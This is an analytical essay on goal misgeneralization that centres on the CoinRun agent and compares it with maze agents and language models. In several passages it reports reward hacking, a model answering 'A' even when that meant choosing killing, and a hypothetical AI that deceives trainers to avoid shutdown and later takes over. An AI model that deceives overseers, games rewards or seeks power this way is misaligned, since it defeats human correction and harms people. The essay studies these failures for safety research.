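Stuart Armstrong, who led one of the CoinRun studies, regards goal misgeneralization and misspecification as variations of a single problem, because in both, the designers understand their goal implicitly but fail to communicate it to the AI. He allows that inner alignment might be an exception, but has come to doubt that it is independent of outer alignment, since how designers solve outer alignment makes inner alignment easier or harder.

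The algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues built for CoinRun fits this view. It explores displaced-coin levels without receiving any reward there, and constructs two reward functions that both fit its training data. A person then sees a high-scoring image for each function and chooses the right one. This single bit settles the reward in the two situations that never occur on standard levels. One bit is enough only because the algorithm has already explored displaced-coin levels and narrowed the possibilities to two.

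CoinRun is a failure of communication in this sense, because the missing bit was in the designers' code but the standard levels never conveyed it to the agent. The boat's designers, however, wrote a reward that didn't match what they wanted, and that reward was fully conveyed to the agent. More varied race courses with the same points for hitting targets would not have conveyed what the designers wanted any better. Armstrong's description is accurate for both cases, but it is too general to help an engineer choose a repair.

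Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, criticizes the division between outer and inner alignment from another direction. Turner argues that we don't have to align an agent precisely and exclusively to its loss function or to an external grader, and that doing so might be harder than alignment itself. The essay also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who doubts that one can generally sort a system's parts into outer and inner alignment. If a reward is mainly a means of shaping an agent, the kind of agent it produces matters more than whether it correctly describes the goal. Judged this way, the coin reward was no better on the standard levels than a reward for reaching the coin's usual spot, because both would have produced the same agent.

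Leong (2024), in *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, traces much of the confusion to systems with narrow tasks. Suppose an AI is rewarded for correct answers and kidnaps people so that they will ask it easy questions. One could say that the reward function should have penalized kidnapping, or that the reward function only needed to cover answers and training should have prevented the kidnapping. Leong proposes stating in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process.

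For CoinRun, we can ask whether the reward function could have taken on the job of teaching the agent to tell the coin from its usual spot. Let *x* be the character's position, *c* the coin's position and *e* the usual spot. Any reward that depends on these positions has the form *R*(*x*, *c*, *e*). On every standard level *c* equals *e*, so

$$R(x, c, e) = R(x, e, e) = R'(x, e)$$

The right-hand side contains no term for the coin. For any reward the designers could have written in terms of these positions, some rule based only on location would have given the same feedback on the standard levels. A different reward might have led the network to learn another habit, but its values could not have shown that the coin was what mattered.

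## Finding the cause by changing the levels or the reward

An engineer who wants the agent to collect the coin has to decide which part of the training to change. Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* follows the high-or-low test with a second version of the distinction, which fits this decision because it classifies failures by cause. A failure is outer misalignment if incorrect training rewards were mainly responsible for it, and inner misalignment if the policy's inductive biases were. How the reward function would score the test levels no longer matters, because the agent doesn't train on them.

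Rewards and biases both contribute to everything a policy does, so Ngo proposes asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few training examples would have been enough, and clearly inner if the bias toward misbehaviour was so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped.

This works well for the CoastRunners boat, because points for finishing the race would have made circling the lagoon a poor strategy. In CoinRun, the designers could have changed the reward, the network and its training method, or the levels. Neither of Ngo's two categories is specifically for the levels.

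### Changing the reward

No training reward in CoinRun was incorrect, so there is nothing to correct in Ngo's sense. A designer could still try a different reward, most simply by raising the reward for the coin from 10 to 100. But on standard levels, this would also increase the reward for arriving at the coin's usual spot. It would hardly affect training anyway, since Langosco and colleagues rescaled rewards automatically.

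Another option is to pay the agent for getting closer to the coin. If *x_t* is the character's horizontal position at timestep *t* and *c* is the coin's, the reward for each timestep could be

$$r_t = |x_{t-1} - c| - |x_t - c|$$

On standard levels, a reward for getting closer to the coin would give the same feedback as a reward for getting closer to the coin's usual spot, as with any reward based on positions. The first reward would also encourage almost every step to the right from the start of the level, long before the coin comes into view, which would probably make "go right" even easier to learn. It would penalize each step past a displaced coin, but standard levels contain no such steps.

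The failure is inner by Ngo's measure, because no change to a reward based on contact or distance could have taught the agent to tell the coin from its usual spot. Ngo mentions speculative proposals for rewards that depend on a network's internal activations. If these worked, designers could penalize an agent for ignoring the coin internally, and more failures would count as outer. Ngo accepts that the classification would change as techniques improve, and sees turning inner failures into outer ones as a useful step toward fixing them.

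### Moving some of the coins

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents with the same reward function but varied the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

jbkjr and Langosco had reported the same experiment in their 2021 post. One commenter, adamShimi, read the chart as showing that 2 percent cut the failures to about a third. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later described 2 percent as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which is too strong if a third of the failures remained.

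The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more common as the share of randomly placed coins rose. They suggested that a few displaced coins might teach an agent that it has to do something more complicated than go right, before it can do it.

The way the researchers counted capability failures may also have contributed to the increase. They measured these failures on the training levels, so they may have scored each agent on its own mix of levels. If so, an agent that gets stuck going after a coin on an awkward ledge counts as a failure, while one that ignores the coin and reaches the end does not. Some of the added failures could then come from agents attempting a harder task. Testing all the agents on the same standard levels would show whether they had become worse at getting past hazards.

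Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move. In one version, they placed it at one of three equally likely positions in the last 20 percent of the level, spaced a tenth of the level's length apart. The coin was therefore away from its usual spot in about two thirds of the training levels. The resulting agents collected coins anywhere in a level, including the first four fifths, where they had never encountered one.

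This result is more surprising than the 2 percent result. "Run to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin" would have worked on every training level, and an agent following that rule would still run past a coin in the middle. The agents' inductive bias apparently favoured the more general rule. One likely reason is that the view scrolls with the character and the network's convolutional layers detect the same patterns anywhere in the image, so a coin four fifths of the way along looks much like a coin near the start.

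A little variety does not always work so well. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment with maze agents, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner during training. As the region grew from size 1 to size 16, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner of the training mazes brings an agent close to the cheese, so the imperfect proxy remains useful, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns nothing unless it turns back.

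### How a small loss can change what the agent learns

It may seem odd that moving 2 percent of the coins has much effect, because an agent that ignores them loses so little. As an illustration, suppose an agent that only runs right touches 55.5 percent of displaced coins by accident, the rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured for random rightward movement. If it collects every coin on the standard levels, its average loss from ignoring the coin is

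$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.555) \times 10 \approx 0.09$$

points out of 10. The 55.5 percent comes from a different experiment, and the calculation leaves out deaths and the discount for delay, so 0.09 is only a rough guide to the size of the loss.

Even a loss this small from missed coins would be the largest remaining loss of reward for an agent as skilled as the network that Hilton and colleagues studied. That network failed about one standard level in 200, which lowered its average reward by 0.05 points. Steering toward the coin also has almost no downside on standard levels, so there is little pressure against learning it.

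The loss is also concentrated in a few runs, where it is large. PPO adjusts the policy according to the difference between the reward and the critic's estimate. On a standard level, a skilled agent gets roughly what the critic predicts, so the adjustments nearly cancel out. When the agent reaches the end of a displaced-coin level, the critic predicts almost 10 points and the agent gets none. When it touches a coin halfway through, the reward arrives much earlier than predicted. Both prediction errors push the network toward using the coin. If a run takes 50 to 500 timesteps, 200 million timesteps contain 400,000 to 4 million runs. About 3,600 to 36,000 of them would end in a missed coin if the agent never changed its behaviour.

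Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a more general account of why small losses add up. They analyse an idealized learner that weighs a policy's performance against its complexity. Leaving out smaller terms and a scaling constant, the learner prefers the policy with the lowest

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

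Here *n* is the number of runs the learner has seen, and *G* is the policy's regret, or how much less reward it gets on average than the best policy. The policy's complexity is *λ*. Roughly, *λ* is low if many slightly different settings of the network's weights perform about equally well.

The first term grows in proportion to *n*, but the second grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The learner can therefore favor a simple policy with a small regret early in training and abandon it later. Suppose, for illustration, that seeking the coin has a *λ* 100 higher than going right. With 2 percent of coins displaced, the learner would switch to seeking the coin after about 10,400 runs. With 0.2 percent displaced, it would need about 132,000. If training stopped after 50,000 runs, the agent trained with 2 percent displaced would seek coins, while the other would still run past them.

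Real agents are not this idealized learner, and nobody has measured *λ* for CoinRun policies. But Elliott and colleagues observed similar stages in a small gridworld. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it was equally likely to be anywhere. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change its regret dropped sharply and its estimated complexity rose. In the second stage the agent pursued a proxy, the corner, even though the cheese was usually elsewhere. Stopping training then would have produced an agent much like the one in CoinRun.

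### Seeking out the levels that matter

If displaced-coin levels are useful but rare, the training method could search for them and use them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* develops this idea. It calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal does badly at the true goal on that level. For example, a level with the coin on a side ledge is distinguishing because an agent that just goes right misses the coin.

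Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. The paper proves that a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can still pass as nearly optimal if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best possible score. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, as in the proof, the loss in the 2 percent example is about 0.009, so training that came within 1 percent of the best score could still end with an agent that only goes right. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, because it leaves out inductive bias.

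The proposed alternative is to minimize the worst regret instead of maximizing the average reward:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi; \Lambda)$$

An adversary picks the mix of levels Λ on which the policy *π* has the most regret under the true reward *R*, and the policy trains on that mix. If an agent always ran past displaced coins, the adversary would fill the mix with levels where it misses the coin, until it learned to collect them. The paper proves that a policy close to optimal in this contest also scores close to the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

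Regret also explains why some new levels would be much less useful than others. If the designers added levels with no coin, the critic might learn that the end wall is worth nothing by itself. But every policy earns 0 on such a level, so running to the end has no regret, and the reward doesn't train the actor to stop doing it. To discourage running past the coin, a level needs a coin that the agent could have collected.

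The researchers tested three gridworlds of their own, not CoinRun: a maze where the cheese is usually in a corner, another where it is usually on a dish, and a game in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included 0 and 100 percent for comparison.

With ordinary random sampling, agents in the corner maze and the keys game pursued the wrong goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 percent of training. In the dish maze, 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that was enough for a large improvement in CoinRun is therefore specific to that game and its training setup.

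The adversarial methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. One of them stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. Another also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, all of these methods worked when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with a smaller share. The most advanced version, which edited levels and used each level's exact best score, worked well at every share above zero in all three games.

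Knowing the best possible score makes a large difference. Without it, the methods estimated regret by comparing the agent's latest score on a level with its highest score there so far. In the keys game, the editing method did worse than random sampling when it used this estimate, because agents rarely scored high by chance on the levels that mattered. A similar problem could arise in CoinRun. If the agent had never touched the coin on a level, its best score there would be 0, so the method would estimate no regret and drop the level. It would more easily detect the missed reward on levels where the agent had sometimes hit the coin by accident.

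These methods don't help if the level generator can't move the coin. When the share of distinguishing levels is exactly zero, a method that only replays levels can't find any, and the editing method succeeded only when its edits could create them. The approach also assumes that the reward favours the true goal on those levels, as the coin reward in CoinRun does.

### Adding one bit of information about the reward

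Armstrong and colleagues moved the coin without giving the agent any reward on the new levels. Their algorithm, ACE, infers two candidate rewards, and a person supplies the one bit of information needed to choose between them. ACE explored 50 levels with the coin moved, going mainly right and saving images from the first 50 timesteps of each. One candidate corresponded to reaching the right-hand end of the level, and the other to getting the coin.

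After further training with the coin candidate as its reward, the agent collected 71.70 percent of displaced coins, compared with 59.13 percent for the standard agent.

A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, without a human choosing between them, and collected 65.42 percent. Averaging may have limited its score for a reason unrelated to its skill. If touching the coin ends the level, an agent can earn both rewards only by running to the end first and then coming back for the coin. It would have to survive the trip in both directions, and would lose the reward for reaching the end if it touched the coin on the way out.

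ACE is a proprietary algorithm owned by Aligned AI, which also employs Armstrong. The paper describes the steps around the algorithm but not how it produces the two candidates, so outsiders cannot judge how much that step depends on features specific to CoinRun.

ACE's agent also had different inputs from the standard agent and extra training on displaced-coin levels, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A useful control would be another agent with the same inputs and extra training, but with the real coin reward. If it also collected about 72 percent of the coins, ACE's inferred reward would be as good as the real one, and the remaining misses would come from limited skill or too little training.

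### Why going right won

On standard levels the two goals earn the same reward, so the reward can't explain why agents learned to go right rather than seek the coin. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that going right is a simple policy in terms of actions, because the agent only has to move as far right as possible. To seek the coin, the network also has to recognise it and choose moves based on its position.

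*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post that grew out of a discussion at a summer school, explains how training might favour simpler goals. A simpler goal should take fewer of the network's parameters to encode, leaving the others free to vary. In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of possible solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line. A search that starts at a random point is more likely to hit the surface. The post presents this as a guess and proposes experiments that its authors had no time to run.

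Its comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is. It compares "pick up coin and go to end of level" with "go to end of the level", and the second goal is simpler because it is half of the first. But the designers wanted only the first half, "pick up the coin", and it is less obvious that this takes more parameters than recognising the end of a level. A better argument is that always moving right is simple. This also fits the permeable-wall test, in which the actor kept going after it passed the end.

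The formula used by Elliott and colleagues gives the guess a more exact form. If two policies have equal regret, the term *nG* is the same for both and only complexity separates them. The odds in favour of the simpler policy are then roughly

$$n^{\lambda_{\text{complex}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}}}$$

With a complexity difference of just 1, the odds would be 100,000 to 1 after 100,000 runs. On this account, adding more standard levels would strengthen the agent's tendency to go right, if going right is the simpler policy.

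Timing may matter as well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are denser than the intended goal, meaning that they provide guidance more often. In CoinRun the coin is off the screen for most of the level, so most of the moves that lead to a reward are to the right with no coin in view. An untrained agent also has to cross the level before it can learn anything about coins, so by the time it reaches the coin often, it already has a policy that works.

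Brown and Young found evidence that early learning can have lasting effects. They trained maze agents to pursue one object and then retrained them to pursue another, but the agents continued to value features of the first. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents relied on it more and valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of training could substantially change what an agent preferred. CoinRun has no separate training stages, but the same effect could occur within a single training run if the agent learns to go right first and detecting the coin would then add little reward. One could test this by training an agent on displaced-coin levels first and then on standard levels. If it kept seeking coins, the order of learning would be part of the explanation.

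Whatever favours going right is not very hard to overcome. The commenter adamShimi pointed out that going right seems much simpler than seeking the coin, yet placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels was enough to change most of the agent's behaviour. On standard levels the two policies earn the same reward, so even a weak bias can lead the agent to go right. The experiments with displaced coins suggest that a modest difference in reward outweighs that bias.

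### Colour, shape and the limits of "simplicity"

Calling the winning goal "simple" is useful only if we can identify the simpler goal before training. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how difficult that can be. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which appeared in random places so that position could not serve as a proxy, and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent preferred the gem 89 percent of the time over 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. One could conclude that colour is simpler than shape for the network, since colour is in the pixels and shape has to be worked out from them.

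*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that when the game shrank each image before passing it to the agent, line objects disappeared about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may sometimes have gone for the gem because it was the only object it could see. The researchers removed this difference in a simplified maze, and most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. These agents were all trained the same way except for their random seeds, which set the networks' initial weights and the training levels.

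Brown and Young got the opposite result in their mazes, where shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses were the most influential feature and the colour black the least. So networks trained by reinforcement learning don't always prefer colour. The preference depends on the objects, how the game draws them and sometimes chance.

The preference for going right has been more consistent. Langosco and colleagues found it across multiple random seeds, Shah and colleagues found it in agents that had a memory and were trained with a different algorithm, and the network published by Hilton's team showed it too. This suggests that the preference comes mainly from the game's structure, since the agent has to go right to earn any reward. None of these groups found a network or training method that produced a coin-seeking agent from standard levels alone. Inductive bias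 is therefore a well-supported part of the explanation, but nobody has confirmed it by changing the bias and getting a different agent.

### What the repairs imply for the label

Langosco and colleagues removed most of the misbehaviour by moving the coins in about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, without changing the reward rule. This doesn't make the failure outer under Ngo's test in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, because the test is about correcting rewards, and the rewards on those levels were already correct. The large effect of a few easily corrected training examples would support calling the failure outer only if "training rewards" also covered the choice of levels, which is the broader meaning that Wentworth gave to outer alignment.

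A successful repair also doesn't prove that the part it changed was the only cause. A network with a bias toward coins could have learned the intended goal on the standard levels, and an ordinary network learned it once the coins were moved. The levels are the practical cause in that designers know how to change them, while nobody has yet shown how to give a CoinRun agent the right bias.

The repairs give stronger evidence that the reward function was not at fault. Training with varied coin positions worked because the original rule already gave 10 for touching a displaced coin and nothing for missing it. ACE did better because it chose the candidate reward that matched this rule. Both results support classifying the failure as goal misgeneralization, and the first suggests repairing the level generator.

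## What the case shows about other AI systems

A platform game matters to AI safety mainly for what it suggests about more capable systems. Researchers have drawn claims of very different strength from the coin agent:

- A correct reward does not guarantee that the trained system will pursue what the reward favours. Langosco and colleagues draw this conclusion, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses it in an argument about catastrophe.
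- Goals can emerge spontaneously in trained systems. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, calls studies like this one the most direct evidence.
- General-purpose AI can pick up wrong goals in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin agent as its illustration.
- Systems with wrong goals may seek power and deceive their operators. Langosco and colleagues give this as a reason to study the problem.

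### An existence proof

The coin agent does establish the claim about correct rewards, because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general lemma that training in an environment ambiguous between two objectives may produce an agent that optimizes the wrong one elsewhere. An environment is ambiguous in this sense if the same policies are optimal for both objectives on all the training distributions. The lemma shows only that this failure is possible, while CoinRun provides an actual case. Langosco and colleagues used a standard training method and left the training game unaltered, changing only the test levels.

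"Spontaneous" is a poor description because, although nobody intended the agent to go right, the training feedback strengthened that behaviour from the start. The *International AI Safety Report* also simplifies when it describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. A reader who took this literally would wrongly expect the agent to stop there, but it ran straight through a permeable end wall.

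### No estimate of how often it happens

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real problem requires varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. But they add that meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee the failure, so we know where it can occur but not how often it does.

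The chance of such a failure in a deployed system depends on at least three things:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{change}) \times P(\text{reliance} \mid \text{change}) \times P(\text{competence} \mid \text{change, reliance})$$

"Change" means that a feature fixed in training differs in deployment, "reliance" means that the system's goal depended on that feature, and "competence" means that the system keeps its skills anyway. The experimenters set the probability of change to 1 by moving the coin. They also chose a feature that predicted the reward perfectly, which makes reliance much more likely than it would be for a random feature. Shah and colleagues mention other features that stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a major world war, but CoinRun provides no estimate of the probabilities for those features.

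Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples give little information about how likely it is. They would like someone to vary many features that are normally fixed and count how many of the changes cause the failure. In CoinRun, for instance, the character always starts on the left, and an experimenter could start it somewhere else.

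A post about that paper, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, gives some idea of how much selection was involved. Two of the five main examples needed no adjustment, but others took work. In a gridworld meant to produce agents that collect too many shields, the agents first learned to run away from the monsters, so the researchers made the monsters faster. They also suspected that a language model might invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but they left this example out because it looked more like odd behaviour than competent pursuit of a goal.

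In one example that researchers didn't have to induce, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a bot that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot, even though it could observe its own negative rewards, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. This supports the claim that competence at the wrong goal can be worse than incompetence. CoinRun can't support that claim, because its agent scores 0 whether it runs past the coin or falls into the first pit.

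Brown and Young come closer to a systematic measurement with their maze agents. Across more than 100 training histories, one score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. They also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history. The mazes are 8 by 8 squares, so the numbers won't carry over to other systems, but the approach might.

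### No search, deception or desire for reward

Langosco and colleagues disclaim any evidence of mesa-optimization, and a network without an internal search could behave exactly as the coin agent does.

Deception would require more than search, because the model would also need to know about the people overseeing it. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that pursues an unwanted goal, knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, and therefore behaves just like the intended model throughout training. The coin agent also looks like the intended agent throughout training, but it was not hiding anything, since the images it received contained no information about its designers or whether they were testing it. Its failure was obvious as soon as someone moved the coin, whereas a model that could recognise a test might pass every such check.

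The agent doesn't seem to pursue reward either, since it runs past the only object that earns any. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that rewards it, as a possible kind of goal misgeneralization. CoinRun is not evidence for that kind, because a system that tampers has come to pursue the reward itself, whereas the coin agent learned a behaviour that preceded the reward in training.

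Power-seeking needs a separate argument as well. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The prediction that misaligned AI will disempower humanity requires a much stronger sense of "misaligned", such as having goals that the system could value enough to outweigh the badness of human disempowerment. The coin agent is misaligned only in the weak sense. CoinRun offers no power to seek, so the agent's behaviour there is not evidence either way about the strong sense.

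### When people give the rewards

CoinRun's reward is a program with an agreed value on every level, so tests can use the original reward to score the agent's behaviour. Many AI systems learn from human ratings instead, and situations that nobody rated have no agreed value.

Rohin Shah used a quiz for more than ten full-time alignment researchers to show how much trouble this classification causes. In one scenario, an AI writes pull requests, or proposed software changes. Programmers merge the useful ones, and the AI gets a reward for each merge. The programmers judge every request correctly during training. After deployment, the AI builds farms where humans must spend all day merging requests that add useless print statements. In the other scenario, the training and judgments are the same, but the AI notices that it is being trained. It writes useful requests to trick the programmers while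 already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

A majority called the plain version outer misalignment, which covers reward misspecification. Almost everyone called the version with the trick inner misalignment, which covers goal misgeneralization. But the trick only adds information to the same story, so if the version with the trick is clearly inner misalignment, the plain version can't be clearly outer misalignment.

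The failure is hard to classify because nobody has said what the reward function is. If the reward is a programmer's judgment of how useful a request is, the farms score badly and the failure is goal misgeneralization. If it is the probability that a human clicks "merge", the farms score extremely well and the reward was wrong. CoinRun has a similar pair of candidates, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching its usual spot, but the designers' code specifies which one applies.

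The researchers may have been less confused than they seem. One reader replied that the plain story had seemed ambiguous but much more likely to be an outer alignment failure, and the added detail could reasonably change such an answer. Shah doubted that this explained most of the responses. Another reader objected that we can often find out what reward people would have given by asking them. That helps when the raters can look at a case calmly afterwards. It doesn't settle the farm case, where the captives would click "merge" and the original programmers presumably would not, so someone still has to decide whose answer counts.

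Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, on the human ratings and then train the AI on the reward model's scores. Like CoinRun's program, the reward model scores every situation. But it scores unrated situations by generalizing from the ratings, and it may generalize badly.

InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues speculate that it had trained mostly on innocent questions, for which an informative answer is also harmless. If so, "give an informative answer" was a proxy goal, much like the CoinRun agent's "go right", and the advice was a case of goal misgeneralization.

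However, the labellers who rated InstructGPT's answers in training were told to put helpfulness above the other two aims. If they preferred informative answers even to harmful questions, the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings were noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. The post about their paper suggests asking whether the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the failure is goal misgeneralization, and if not, it is specification gaming.

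Even a clear answer to that question might not settle the classification. Suppose that 60 percent of labellers would prefer a refusal, and that the training data contain three such comparisons, each from a different labeller. There is about a 35 percent chance that at least two of the three favour the harmful answer. The labellers' general view and the feedback the model received would then support different classifications. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that misspecification and misgeneralization can occur together, and noisy ratings are one way this can happen.

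### Language models that learn to answer "A"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models, which they compare with the coin agent. They turned 1,266 maths word problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and always put the right answer at option A. They rewarded models for choosing the right option and using the required format. Only right answers earned the reward for correctness, but a model could earn it every time by choosing A. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled, then tested all the models on 135 new questions with the right answers in random positions.

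The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got about 67 percent of questions right after shuffled training. After always-A training, it chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, dropped from 82 to 31 percent. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy and mostly avoided the shortcut of choosing A.

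Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A. In one case, a model calculated a price difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but selected A, which was 3 dollars. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an automatic check of the numbers found this mismatch in 19 percent of answers, while another language model judged it to be present in 66 percent. The true rate is uncertain, but the mismatch is better evidence of retained ability than CoinRun provides, because these models wrote out the solution, while researchers still don't know whether the coin agent can recognise a displaced coin.

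The analogy holds well for the reward, a simple program with an agreed value on every question. It was correct throughout training, so "reward misspecification" would be the wrong label here too. But the feedback differs. In CoinRun, a skilled agent loses little or nothing on standard levels by seeking the coin, whereas a language model that solves two thirds of the problems earns the correctness reward two thirds of the time and could earn it every time by choosing A. The feedback therefore pushes weaker models toward the shortcut. The first stage of training probably made this worse, because the models had to answer with a letter alone, without writing out any reasoning. More capable models had less to gain from the shortcut, which may be part of why some avoided it, although Mishra and colleagues found that size alone did not determine the outcome.

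The analogy is weaker for the goal. The coin agent uses its skill at jumping and dodging to reach the end of the level, but arithmetic doesn't help a model choose answer A. A fixed rule that ignores the question predicts the model's choice almost perfectly, so the behavior looks more like a shortcut policy than a goal. It also arguably fails Shah and colleagues' requirement that the task be non-trivial.

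The habit spread beyond maths. On 50 questions from a general knowledge test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for its controls. Another prompt asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it by honest work. It chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, it still chose killing 70 percent of the time when that was option A. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that varied data may repair a system less completely when added late than when included from the start, as the displaced coins were in the CoinRun experiments.

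### Failures that researchers build in

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a starker failure by preparing the model for it. They trained a small language model on 1,500 transcripts to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions marked "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", and "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions marked A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent. On identical questions marked B, it fell from 40 percent to zero because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

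Their explanation is that training changed which policy the model used and left the policies themselves alone. In a simplified version, policy *i* has weight *w_i*, proportional to *e*^*η_i*, and earns an average training reward *r_i*. If *R̄* is the average reward of the whole mixture, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

Policies that earn less than the best one fade away. If policies *i* and *j* tie for the best reward *r*\*, then

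$$\frac{d(\eta_i - \eta_j)}{dt} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar{R})$$

so whichever starts with more weight pulls further ahead for as long as worse policies remain in the mixture. Going right and seeking the coin tie in this way on standard CoinRun levels. If something like going right was more common early in training, its lead could have grown without any difference in reward. This is only suggestive, because an untrained CoinRun network does not contain two finished policies.

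The experiment is weaker evidence about natural failures than CoinRun is, because Barzdukas and colleagues taught their model to refuse, whereas nobody taught the coin agent to ignore coins. They present their result as an existence proof that may not resemble natural cases.

In a summary of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal reports that training a language model on perfectly labelled outcomes can make it more prone to reward hacking, even when the training and test sets come from the same distribution. The researchers generated answers under one prompt and trained the model on them under another. About a third of the reasoning traces stated an intention to pass the tests. The outcomes were right, but some of the reasoning behind them was not what a designer would want to reinforce. Correct labels are the main similarity to CoinRun, where the failure appears only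 when the coin is moved.

### How coherent the failures of language models are

The coin agent makes the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models by dividing their errors into a consistent part, the bias, and a part that varies between attempts:

$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}}$$

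Hägele and colleagues measured the incoherence of models' errors on a scale from 0, where a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes are random. They tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety evaluations. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, and larger models were not reliably more coherent. They conclude that research should give relatively more attention to reward hacking and misspecified goals in training, and less to restraining a perfect optimizer of the wrong goal.

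On this evidence, the coin agent is a poor example of how those models usually failed on long tasks. But Hägele and colleagues measured the mix of consistent and random errors, not the harm they did, and one rare, consistent error could matter more than many random ones. They also needed tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what they can say about hidden objectives. None of their benchmarks deliberately changed a feature that had stayed fixed throughout training, as the displaced-coin test does. Such a feature is much harder to identify in a language model's training than in CoinRun, where the coin never moved.
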